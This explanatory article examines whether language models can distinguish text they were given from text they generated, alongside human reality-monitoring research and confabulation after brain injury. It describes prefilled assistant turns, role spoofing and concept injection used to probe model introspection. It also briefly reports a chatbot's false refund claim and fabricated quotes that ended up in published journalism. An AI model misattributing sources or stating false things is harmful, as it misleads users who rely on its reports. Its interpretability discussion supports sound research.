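# Can neural networks tell what they were given from what they generated?

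## What the question asks and how language models handle input and output

Source monitoring is judging where a piece of information came from. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. They know, for example, that they heard news on the radio and did not dream it, or that a colleague made a suggestion and they only agreed with it. Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. Neural networks that read and write text raise a similar question, because some of the content they work with comes from the input and some they supply themselves. Researchers can test whether a network carries internal signals that separate the two, since they can record and alter almost everything it computes.

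Suppose an assistant is asked about a document and answers "your document states X" when the document doesn't say that. Something close to this happened in February 2026 at the technology site Ars Technica. A reporter writing about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the plotting library matplotlib, pasted Shambaugh's blog post into ChatGPT. By the reporter's own account, quoted in Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, he ended up with a paraphrase instead of Shambaugh's actual words. The article then quoted the blog as saying that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". That sentence is not in the blog, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The published accounts don't establish whether ChatGPT presented its sentences as quotations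 or the reporter mistook a paraphrase for a quotation. Either way, the article attributed ChatGPT's words to Shambaugh.

### From text to activations and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

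Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, the vector at each position acts as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer takes the vector h and adds to it twice:

h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, and much of the factual recall seems to happen there. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. The numbers in these vectors, together with the model's other intermediate results, are its activations. Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers and a residual stream of 2,560 numbers per token.

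For attention, each layer computes three more vectors at each position, called the query, key and value. The query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind the position contains, and the value encodes the information itself. The layer compares the current position's query with the keys of all positions so far, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when new tokens arrive, so the software stores them for reuse in a key-value cache, or KV cache.

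A language model receives the tokens it has generated through the same channel as the user's text, and its activations contain no separate flag for "generated here". Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that cached keys and values can be computed exactly from the residual stream, and that the next prediction depends on the residual vectors regardless of how they were produced. If a user pastes in the same sentence the model would have written, at the same place in the same conversation, the activations are identical, provided the arithmetic runs in the same order. A speculative forum post, *Notes on Transformer Consciousness*, similarly points out that nothing inside an attention block or an MLP differs between generating a token and reading it.

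The cache does, however, keep traces of how the model processed earlier tokens, including its predictions of the next token. After "The capital of France is", the upper layers compute a strong prediction of "Paris". If the next token in the conversation is "bread", later layers can in principle compare it with what remains of that prediction. The comparison gives evidence about authorship, but it can mislead. The software draws tokens at random, so a model sometimes produces a token it had rated as improbable, and if someone else inserts the most likely continuation, there is no mismatch to find.

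Chat assistants have one more cue. The software wraps every message in special tokens that name its role: user, assistant, or system for the operator's standing instructions. The experiments in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) place the same text under each of the three role tags, so that only the tag differs. But a role tag only records the role that the calling program assigned. In the standard use of the interface described in Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the developer sends the earlier turns with each request, including the assistant's, and can write an assistant turn that no model produced. If the last message is an unfinished assistant turn, the model continues it. Anthropic's example is a multiple-choice question followed by the start of an answer, "The best answer is (".

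Text that someone else places in the model's own turn in this way is called a prefill. Some of Anthropic's models reject prefills with an error. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the phase in which a model processes a prompt before generating anything.) A model doesn't have to rely on the tags to track roles. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes tracking roles by the tokens around a message from tracking them by style and meaning. The second method can work because a short instruction probably comes from a user and a block of structured data probably comes from a tool.

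Telling given text from generated text is in one respect easier for a model than for a person, because the model's context holds every turn word for word and human memory keeps no such record. When *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could identify a word they had just generated, the word was still in the context, so they could look it up and did not need to infer its source.

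### Four distinctions

Distinguishing what a model was given from what it generated involves at least four judgements, and a model that succeeds at one may still fail at the others.

A language model can take a fact from its prompt or recall it from training. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) call the first contextual knowledge and the second parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights. They start with the case of Air Canada, which was found liable for a chatbot's false statement about refunds on bereavement fares. A model can also state a correct fact but get its source wrong, for example by writing "your document states" before a fact it recalled from training that isn't in the document.

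When a fact is in both the document and the model's weights, researchers cannot tell from the answer alone which one the model used. Brink and colleagues avoid this problem by first testing which names a model can produce without the passage. They then delete those names from the passages and leave in the names the model does not know, so that each answer has only one available source.

A separate question is whether the model wrote the words in its own turn or someone else put them there. The answer is in the records of the software that ran the model, not in the model itself. Researchers create test cases by prefilling an answer or swapping in another model's text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, call text on-policy if the model generated it in the current setting, and off-policy otherwise. Who wrote a sentence doesn't determine where its information came from.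 A model may write a sentence itself but take every fact in it from the document, and a prefill may contain something that is in neither the document nor the weights.

A model's activations can also represent something that appears nowhere in the text, such as bread when the sentence it is processing has nothing to do with food. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) produced this state deliberately by adding a pattern for an unrelated word to the activations on a sentence's tokens. He then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. The model cannot tell the sentence and the added word apart by position, because both are represented at the same tokens.

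Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, raise the question of whether a model can tell what is visible in an image from what it expects to be there. Typically, another network converts the image into vectors that the language model processes alongside the text. The model has also learned in training which things tend to appear together, so a photograph of a laid table makes "fork" a likely word whether or not there is a fork. This resembles the contrast between prompt and training memory, except that the evidence comes in degrees. A fork may be blurred, tiny or half under a napkin, whereas a document either contains a given sentence or doesn't.

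When an assistant wrongly says "Your document states X", X may come from training or from a summary that the assistant wrote three turns earlier and now treats as part of the document. A signal that marked recall from training could miss the second kind of error.

### Encoded, used, reported

The claim that a model "knows" where something came from can mean three things, and the evidence for each differs. The model encodes the source if a researcher can read it from the activations. It uses the source if that information affects its behaviour. It reports the source if it states it correctly when asked.

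The usual tool for showing that something is encoded is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Researchers run the model on many examples whose source they know, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fit the classifier to predict the source. They then test it on examples it has not seen. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Take an imaginary model with only two activations, x₁ and x₂, and a probe with weights 2 and −1 and constant −2:

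score = 2x₁ − x₂ − 2

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into the probability that an answer came from the prompt and not from training memory. A score above 0 means a probability above 50%.

| x₁ | x₂ | True source | Score | Probability of "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | prompt | 3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2.5 | prompt | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | memory | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2 | memory | −2 | 0.12 |

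With the cut at 0, the probe classifies two of the four examples correctly. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of detectors that doesn't require choosing a cut. It equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Pairing each of the two prompt examples with each of the two memory examples gives four pairs. The prompt example has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

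Even a probe with a high AUROC may show little. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models map different inputs to different internal representations. Any difference between two prompts therefore leaves some difference in the activations, which a flexible enough classifier could in principle find. A simple probe that still works on new kinds of text is a more interesting result.

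A probe could also score above chance by picking up on topic alone. In the data of Brink and colleagues, the passages for recalled answers lean towards countries and nationalities, while those for answers read from the prompt lean towards towns and birthplaces. Brink and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers on only the wording, to see how well such cues could distinguish the two kinds of passage.

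A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the vectors at the objects' positions flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the vectors at those positions, but changing them no longer affected the answer. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a signal to show that the model uses it.

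One such intervention is patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and see what changes in the output. For example, G. and Lindsey let a model answer a request to think of a food, then overwrote the cached keys and values at the user's tokens with those from a request to describe haggis, leaving the visible text unchanged. If the model changes its verdict on whether someone prefilled its answer, the verdict must depend on the cache at those positions. It is harder to say what information the copied activations carried, since whole vectors hold many things at once. Li and colleagues make a narrower edit. They replace only the few directions along which the model's own message differs most from the same text under the user's tag, and they repeat the edit with random directions as a control.

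Concept injection adds a vector to the activations instead of copying them. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average over other words. He then multiplied the result by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream at one layer. In the two-number example, adding the vector (2, −1) to the activations (1, 2) gives (3, 1), and the probe's score rises from −2 to 3. The experiment tests whether the model's behaviour also changes, which can't be determined from this arithmetic.

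Injection has its own weaknesses, because it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training and the vector may carry more than the intended meaning. Timing also matters. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injects the vector only while the software builds the cache for a first, fixed exchange, and switches it off before asking the model about the injection. The cache then holds traces of the vector that nobody could infer from the text, and any correct answer has to draw on them.

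At the level of report, researchers also need to test a model on texts it didn't write, because a model that claims every text as its own is right about all the texts it wrote. Lindsey adds that the report has to depend on the state it describes. For example, a model may call itself a transformer because training taught it the phrase, and it would do so whatever was happening inside it. He also excludes reports that a model could infer by rereading its own output. That condition suits questions about internal activity, but it would be too strict for a question about who wrote a message, where the role tags are legitimate evidence.

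If a model fails to report a signal, the signal may still be present. In the basic version of the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the model was most likely to answer "no" when asked whether anyone had injected a concept, even though its later layers contained a readable sign of the injection.

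## How people tell perception from imagination

A person who remembers locking the front door may have locked it or only meant to. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued in 1981 that memories carry no label for their source, so people have to infer it from what they contain. In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay developed the idea into the source-monitoring framework, which also covers telling one outside source from another, such as which friend said something, and one inner source from another, such as whether you said something or only thought it.

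*The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the main cues for telling perception from imagination as perceptual detail, context and cognitive operations. Memories of things people perceived tend to include more colours, sounds and positions, and more about the time and place. Memories of things they imagined tend to include more traces of the mental work of imagining, such as searching for a word or building up a picture.

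These are only tendencies. Someone who imagines a scene vividly and without effort may later remember it as real, and a glimpse of something in poor light may later seem imagined. People mostly make the judgement quickly and without noticing, but they can also make it slowly, by looking for other memories they would expect to have if the event had happened. For example, a person unsure whether they locked the front door might remember putting the key back in a pocket.

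In a typical word-pair experiment, participants see some pairs complete, such as "bacon and eggs", and others with a gap, such as "salt and ?", where they have to supply the second word in their heads. Later they see the first word of each pair, mixed with new words, and say whether they saw or imagined its partner. They may report an imagined "pepper" as seen, or a seen "eggs" as imagined. They may also recognise a word that never appeared, and then they tend to say that it came from outside. The framework has an explanation for this: a new word brings back no memory of having produced it. (Researchers have since given word-pair tests to language models too.)

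Other versions use pictures. In *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures*, Stephan-Otto, Siddi and colleagues (2017) showed 26 people the names of 45 common items and pictures of 45 other items. Someone who imagines a teapot when reading the word may later falsely remember seeing a picture of one.

### Perky's tomato

People can also confuse the two while they are looking. In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to visualise objects, such as a red tomato or a green leaf, on a blank wall. As they did so, according to Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?*, she secretly projected barely visible images of the same objects there. All the participants took the projections for their own imagery. Some said they would have thought the image real if they hadn't known they were imagining it.

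This result may mean that the brain discounts any sensory signal that matches what the person intends to imagine. It seems to do something similar during movement and speech, when it predicts the sensations that a person's own actions will cause and dampens them.

Later experiments had mixed results. According to Gershman's *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019), Segal and Fusella found that people were worse at detecting faint stimuli while imagining something, especially when the imagined thing and the stimulus involved the same sense. Farah and Smith found that imagery can help detection. Some attempts to replicate Perky's findings failed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023), one reason is that several of them tested each participant many times, and people start looking for a real image once they know one may appear.

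Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by testing each person only once. They recruited 400 people online and asked them to imagine a grating (a patch of parallel stripes) tilted left or right while watching flickering noise. After each trial, participants rated how vivid their imagery was, from 1 to 5. The first nine trials showed only noise. On the tenth, a real grating slowly appeared, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or perpendicular to it. Participants then said whether a grating had been on the screen or they had only imagined it.

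Dijkstra and Fleming compared three accounts. In the formulas below, X is the signal from the eyes, V is the signal from imagery and α is a weight. X and V each have two components, one per direction of tilt, so imagining a grating tilted one way doesn't strengthen the signal for a grating tilted the other way.

| Account | Signal used to judge reality | Vividness of imagery | Effect of imagining the same grating |
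|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | X | V | None |
| Suppression, as in Perky | αX − V | V | Fewer people judge it real |
| Mixing | V + αX | V + αX | More people judge it real, and their imagery seems more vivid |

After exclusions, 272 people remained. Of those who had imagined the same grating they were shown, 41% judged the one shown to be real, compared with 25% of those who had imagined the perpendicular one. In the first group, people who judged it real rated their imagery as more vivid than those who did not (an average of 3.12, compared with 2.16). Both results fit the idea that perception and imagination mix, and the first is the opposite of what would be expected from Perky's result.

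The real grating may have surprised people, leading them to rate its vividness instead of the vividness of their imagery. To rule this out, a second experiment showed no grating. Of the 339 participants in the final sample, 40 still reported seeing one, and they had rated their imagery as more vivid than the others had (2.8 against 2.29).

A weakness of the first experiment is that Dijkstra and Fleming excluded 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. In the perpendicular group, the wrong tilt was the one people had been imagining, so some of those excluded may also have mistaken imagery for reality. Leaving them out may have widened the gap between 41% and 25%. The second experiment doesn't have this problem, because the people counted as mistaken had reported the grating they were imagining.

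### A threshold for reality

If imagined and real signals mix, people need a way to tell whether a signal is real. In Dijkstra and Fleming's model, they judge a signal real if its total strength exceeds a "reality threshold". This usually works because imagery tends to be weaker than perception.

Suppose that real signals have an average strength of 2 and imagined ones 0.8, that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 1.5. (All these numbers are invented.) With Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve below z, the share of imagery that passes for real is

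1 − Φ((1.5 − 0.8)/1) = 1 − Φ(0.7) ≈ 24%

By the same method, 31% of real signals fall below the threshold and pass for imagination. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | Imagery judged real | Real signals judged imagined |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 42% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 12% | 50% |

No threshold removes both errors, because the two curves overlap. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is about 0.80 here.

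Suppose someone imagines a thing while it is actually there. The averages of the two signals add up to 2.8. If the signals vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum is √2, about 1.41, and 82% of the combined signals cross the threshold of 1.5, compared with 69% of real signals without imagery. Imagining something that is present therefore makes a person more likely to judge it real, as in the experiment.

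Vivid imagery is harder to tell from perception. If a person's imagined signals averaged 1.5 instead of 0.8, half of them would be mistaken for real ones at a threshold of 1.5. Raising the threshold to 2.2 would bring that back to 24%, but then 58% of real signals would be mistaken for imagined ones. At a threshold of 1.75, both error rates would be about 40%.

The experiments only partly support this. In the second experiment, people who wrongly reported a grating had given higher vividness ratings on the earlier trials too, as a fixed threshold predicts. But in the first experiment, among people imagining the same grating, those with more vivid imagery on earlier trials were more likely to dismiss the real grating as imagined. A fixed threshold predicts the opposite, because vivid imagery adds more to the combined signal. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to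 set a good threshold. But a higher threshold for people with vivid imagery can't explain both results. If it rose by less than the vividness, they would still dismiss the real grating less often than others, and if it rose by more, they would make fewer false reports in the second experiment.

Expectation matters as well. With the first set of invented numbers, a signal of strength s is more likely real than imagined if

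s > 1.4 + ln(number of imagined signals ÷ number of real signals)/1.2

If real and imagined signals are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1.4, midway between the averages. If only one signal in ten is real, the best threshold rises to about 3.2, and 89% of real signals fall below it.

Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that something like this happened to Perky's participants. In 1910 few people would have expected a hidden projector, so imagination was the obvious explanation for a faint tomato on the wall. As projected images became common, thresholds may have fallen, which would help explain why the Perky effect faded over the century. The original result may also have been a false positive from a small sample. Or perhaps the tomato looked real to the participants, but they concluded that it couldn't be real.

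Imagery might also work like attention, by amplifying the signal from the eyes instead of adding to it. Dijkstra and Fleming give two reasons to doubt this. People who cannot form mental images do as well as others on a task that requires attention to a visual feature. And attention helps more when the signal is stronger, whereas imagery seems to add evidence regardless of the input. Amplification also wouldn't explain why seeing a real grating makes imagery seem more vivid.

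### Do people notice the confusion?

Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested whether people who mistake imagery for perception still sense that something is wrong. They ran two experiments, with 102 and 111 people. On each trial, participants said whether there was a grating in visual noise and how confident they were. In some blocks of trials they imagined the grating they were looking for, in others a perpendicular one, and in others nothing.

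The measure of bias was the criterion, the strength of evidence at which a person starts to answer "yes":

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z is the inverse of Φ, the hit rate is the share of real gratings that a person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of empty trials on which they report one. A lower c means more "yes" answers. Imagining the target lowered c from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second.

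People who knew that imagery had this effect should have trusted their "yes" answers less while imagining the target. To test for this, the researchers estimated how much evidence people needed before they gave a confident "yes" or a confident "no". If people had no insight, both cut-offs should move with c and stay equally far from it. If they had full insight, the cut-offs should stay where they were without imagery, which would put the confident "yes" further from c than the confident "no". In simulations of full insight, the difference between the two distances was 0.4. The estimates from the real data were −0.07 and −0.14, and the upper limits of their 95% intervals were 0.22 and 0.15. These results count against full insight but are compatible with a little insight.

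The researchers call the standard tests on the confidence ratings themselves inconclusive overall. Only the second experiment showed a significant effect, with people more confident in a "yes" while imagining the target.

When asked at the end of the second experiment, however, participants knew that imagining the same grating had made them more likely to report one. Their answers averaged 68 on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant much more likely. But those who gave higher answers hadn't been noticeably more affected. People seem to know about the tendency in general without being able to correct for it on a particular trial.

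### Where the judgement happens in the brain

The mixing model assumes that seeing and imagining share some machinery. Brain scans had long suggested this, but each point in a scan averages over many thousands of neurons, so two separate groups of neurons could look like one. A 2026 study in Science by Varun Wadia and colleagues looked at single neurons. According to Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026), the brain appeared to use the same neurons and the same code for imagined and perceived objects.

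In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, published in Neuron in 2025, Dijkstra and colleagues looked for the reality signal itself. According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination from reality*, 26 people looked for faint diagonal lines in noise while imagining lines in the same or the perpendicular direction. Real lines were present half the time. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked blood flow in their brains as an indirect measure of activity. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region that helps to recognise objects and faces, predicted whether people judged the lines to be real, both when they had seen them and when they had only imagined them.

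When that activity rose, so did activity in the anterior insula, further forward in the brain. The researchers think that the fusiform gyrus carries the combined strength of perception and imagery, and that the anterior insula turns it into a yes-or-no judgement. But the scans show only that activity in the two regions rises together. Dijkstra told Popular Science that frontal regions might instead decide on the basis of some other signal and then boost activity in the fusiform gyrus. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, showing that the fusiform signal causes the judgement would require stimulating the region and seeing whether things then seem more or less real. Dijkstra's group plans to try this.

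People can't be judging whether an image is real only by how strong it is. Dijkstra told Scientific American that someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly still probably won't think it's real, because pink elephants don't exist.

Studies of memory point to a different region, the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. The evidence from scans is weaker than its reputation suggests. Lavallé and colleagues pooled nine studies, with 172 healthy people in total, that compared brain activity when participants remembered items they had generated themselves and items from outside. At a lenient statistical threshold, this region was more active for self-generated items. But the analysis tests thousands of small volumes of the brain at once, and some will pass a lenient threshold by chance. After correction for this, the difference in the prefrontal region was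 no longer significant. The only significant result was lower activity for self-generated items in pathways connected to the anterior thalamus, deep in the brain.

Nine studies may be too few to detect the prefrontal effect after correction. The analysis also left out studies that examined only a preselected region, and much of the earlier support for the prefrontal cortex came from those. Interventions provide better evidence, since stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex has improved performance on reality-monitoring tasks. Damage to frontal regions can also leave patients unable to tell real memories from invented ones.

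Other scanning results fit the cues in the source-monitoring framework. According to the review *Defining imagination*, regions that process context respond more strongly when people remember a past event than when they imagine a future one. The anterior hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex show the opposite pattern, which the review attributes to the extra work of constructing an event.

### Why have such a mechanism?

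Gershman proposes that the brain needs to tell real from imagined to learn. He borrows the idea from generative adversarial networks, a machine-learning method that trains two networks against each other. A generator produces imitations of the data, and a discriminator receives both real and imitated samples and estimates which are which. The discriminator learns from its mistakes, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real, so the imitations become more realistic over time.

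In the basic version, with real and generated samples equally common, the best possible discriminator assigns a sample x the probability

P(real | x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

where p_real(x) and p_generated(x) say how likely each source is to produce x. With the invented signal strengths above, a signal of strength 3 would be real with a probability of 0.87, and one of strength 1.4 with a probability of 0.5. If the generator became perfect, the answer would be 0.5 for every sample and the discriminator could only guess.

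Gershman proposes that the visual system acts as the generator, and that a person experiences as real whatever the discriminator accepts. In his example, people looking at bathroom wallpaper seem to see its pattern clearly even at the edge of their vision, where the eye takes in little detail. They are just as sure that the wallpaper continues behind their heads, but they don't experience seeing it there, so confidence alone doesn't explain why something looks real. He argues that the brain simulates the edge of vision convincingly enough for the discriminator to accept it, but doesn't do this for the area behind the head.

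He calls all this highly speculative, and nobody yet knows what learning rule neurons could use for it. Adversarial training also pushes the generator towards samples that nobody could tell from real ones, so the theory needs to explain why most adults' mental images stay much fainter than what they see.

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, see the problem as a side effect of an efficient design. Someone who wants to know whether a couch will fit through a door can imagine turning it, but the answer is only useful if imagination draws on what the person has learned from seeing objects move. If the brain kept a complete second copy of the perceptual system for this, it would never confuse perception with imagination, but the copy would be very wasteful. If it copied only the scene, the copy would lack the knowledge needed to work out what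 happens next. Reusing the perceptual system avoids both problems, but it means that activity in that system could come from either perception or imagination.

Dijkstra and colleagues then consider two ways to tell perception from imagination. First, imagination might use only part of the perceptual system. When someone imagines whether a couch will fit through a door, for example, its colour doesn't matter, so an image without fine sensory detail could count as imagined. But some imagining needs that detail. After food poisoning, recalling exactly how the food looked and tasted helps people avoid similar food.

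The other possible cue is a sign of deliberate control left by imagining, but it is unreliable because images also come to mind unbidden and people use deliberate control in perception when they direct their attention. Since neither cue is reliable alone, the paper concludes that the brain must weigh several together and adjust to the task. This goes beyond the 2023 model, in which the judgment depended on strength alone, and is close to the source-monitoring framework's long-standing account of memory.

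The two theories could both be true, but they predict different effects of damage, and neither paper tests these predictions. If the discriminator trains the generator, losing it should gradually make a person's imagery and perception less accurate. If the check exists only to prevent confusion, losing it should cause the person to confuse the two without making either less accurate.

### Misremembering which ideas came from a chatbot

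The framework predicts that people will confuse two sources that leave similar memories. People usually recognise words they produced better than words they only read, but they can still be poor at remembering who produced what. In an experiment by Landau and Marsh, people who alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out material from the experimenter later misattributed much of it. Chatbots create a similar situation because their text can look much like the user's own.

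Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to come up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each idea. The participants worked alone for half the ideas and half the sentences, and had to copy text from a chatbot for the rest. About a week later, they saw the 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether they had come up with the idea, and written the sentence, on their own or with AI support.

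They got the source of the idea right 65.8% of the time and the source of the sentence 72.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. For ideas, the results depended heavily on how the two steps were combined (these are estimates from a statistical model, and the last column follows from the one before it):

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Said the idea was their own |
|---|---|---|---|
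| Own | Own | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 62.3% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 20.7% |

When people had written the sentence themselves, they claimed 62.3% of the chatbot's ideas as their own. They still had some memory of the source, since they claimed 92.4% of the ideas that were theirs. But who wrote the sentence strongly affected whose idea they said it was. The framework could explain this effect, because writing a sentence leaves memories of mental work, and people may take these as a sign that the idea was theirs too. The design may have strengthened the effect, because the test showed only the sentences, without the original ideas.

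Participants were less confident about their answers when AI had been involved. They still overestimated how well they had done overall, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

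## Confabulation after brain injury

People who mistake a chatbot's idea for their own are wrong about one memory, and they can usually accept a correction. Some brain injuries cause a much deeper confusion, which neurologists call confabulation. Patients give false accounts of what they did yesterday or have to do today, and they believe what they say.

*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman who had a brain haemorrhage when an aneurysm burst. About four weeks later, she arrived at a rehabilitation unit in Bern. She could recall almost nothing new and did not know she was in a hospital. She thought several of the rooms were hers and explained how she had arranged them. She walked into another patient's room and called it her living room. She left a test session to watch her children, who she said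 were playing on the terrace, and one morning she packed her suitcase and told a nurse she had to go and feed her little boy. All her children were adults, and she got upset whenever anyone told her so.

Such stories mostly consist of pieces of the patient's real past, so a stranger may not notice anything wrong. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, mention a man waiting for a brain scan who told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that he had problems too and sent him for a scan. The friend didn't exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Contrary evidence rarely changes the patient's mind. A review by Schnider (2003) describes a patient in Bern who believed he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window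 didn't look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described the condition in the late nineteenth century, often in heavy drinkers. Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder, results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) that damages structures deep in the brain. Today doctors most often report this kind of confabulation after a burst aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, which joins the arteries at the front of the brain's two halves (Schnider, 2013, *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*). Head injuries and inflammation of the brain can also cause it.

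### Four forms

Schnider distinguishes four forms:

| Form | What the patient does | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions in memory tests | Adds words or details that the test didn't contain | Common after brain damage, and healthy people do it too |
| Momentary | Makes false statements in conversation or in answer to questions | The form doctors report most often |
| Fantastic | Tells stories that defy all plausibility | Severe confusion, dementia or psychosis |
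| Behaviourally spontaneous | Acts on the false belief, and is confused about time, place and situation | Damage to one region at the front of the brain, or to areas connected with it |

Fantastic confabulations made up less than 5% of all confabulations in work that Dalla Barba and La Corte cite, but they may still occur in many patients. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, found them at least occasionally in 12 of 20 patients.

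In the Bern patients, one form of confabulation could occur without another, so the forms don't seem to be degrees of a single disorder. The woman with the suitcase added no false words when she recalled a word list. Another patient added 37, compared with an average of one in healthy people, yet she knew where she was and never confabulated in conversation. Patients who added more wrong words also tended to recall more of the right ones. Schnider and colleagues suggest that intrusions are a side effect of searching a poor memory widely.

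### The repeated picture task

The 1996 study compared six patients who had acted on their confabulations with ten equally forgetful patients who had not. It tested whether the first group confused memories from different times. Amnesic patients usually can't say when they learned something, so the test had to detect any confusion without asking them about it.

In the first run, patients saw 80 different pictures in 120 presentations of two seconds each. Eight pictures appeared six times each, and the other 72 appeared once. For each presentation, the patient said whether the picture had already appeared in that run. Patients could answer correctly from familiarity alone, because any picture that seemed familiar had to be a repeat.

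An hour later the patients saw the same pictures in a different order, with a different eight as the repeated ones. The examiner told them to forget the first run and to say "yes" only to repeats within the second. Now every picture was familiar, and patients had to sense whether the familiarity came from a few minutes ago or from an hour ago. The measure was the rise in false alarms, adjusted for how many repeats the patient detected:

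score = (false alarms₂ / hits₂) − (false alarms₁ / hits₁)

A hypothetical patient with 30 hits in both runs, and 3 false alarms in the first but 18 in the second, would score 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Five of the six confabulators took the test, and all five scored higher than every other patient and healthy control. Simple storage didn't separate the groups, and some confabulators recognised pictures in the first run as well as healthy people did.

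This could happen because new information registers so weakly that old memories dominate, or because patients fail to suppress old memories once something has called them up. Schnider and his colleague Radek Ptak tested both explanations in 1999 with six confabulators and 12 comparable amnesic patients (numbers from Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed*). The patients completed four runs, with breaks of 1, 5 and 30 minutes between them. Weak registration should make patients miss repeats, while failed suppression should produce more false alarms with every run. Both groups missed repeats at similar rates, but only the confabulators' false alarms rose steeply, and they were still rising after the 30-minute break.

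Schnider's group tracked eight confabulators for five years, and all but one stopped confabulating. When they stopped, their scores on the later runs returned to normal. Their scores on other tests of memory and planning didn't match their recovery as reliably.

The groups were small, and the researchers had matched them for the severity of amnesia. Schnider concedes that the task may not predict confusion very well in studies that instead included everyone with a particular disease. It also provides little evidence about the other three forms.

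### A filter for the present

The confabulators' injuries overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets near the midline, and in the neighbouring basal forebrain. A few patients instead had damage in areas directly connected to the orbitofrontal region. In amnesic patients who didn't confabulate, the damage centred on the hippocampal area, which stores new memories. Brain scans of healthy people doing the task showed the same division, with activity in the hippocampal area during the first run and in the orbitofrontal region during later runs.

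Schnider's group also recorded electrical activity from the scalps of healthy people. When people correctly rejected a picture on its first appearance in the second run, their brain response differed from the response to all other pictures between 220 and 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Signs of learning and recognition came later, at 400 to 480 milliseconds.

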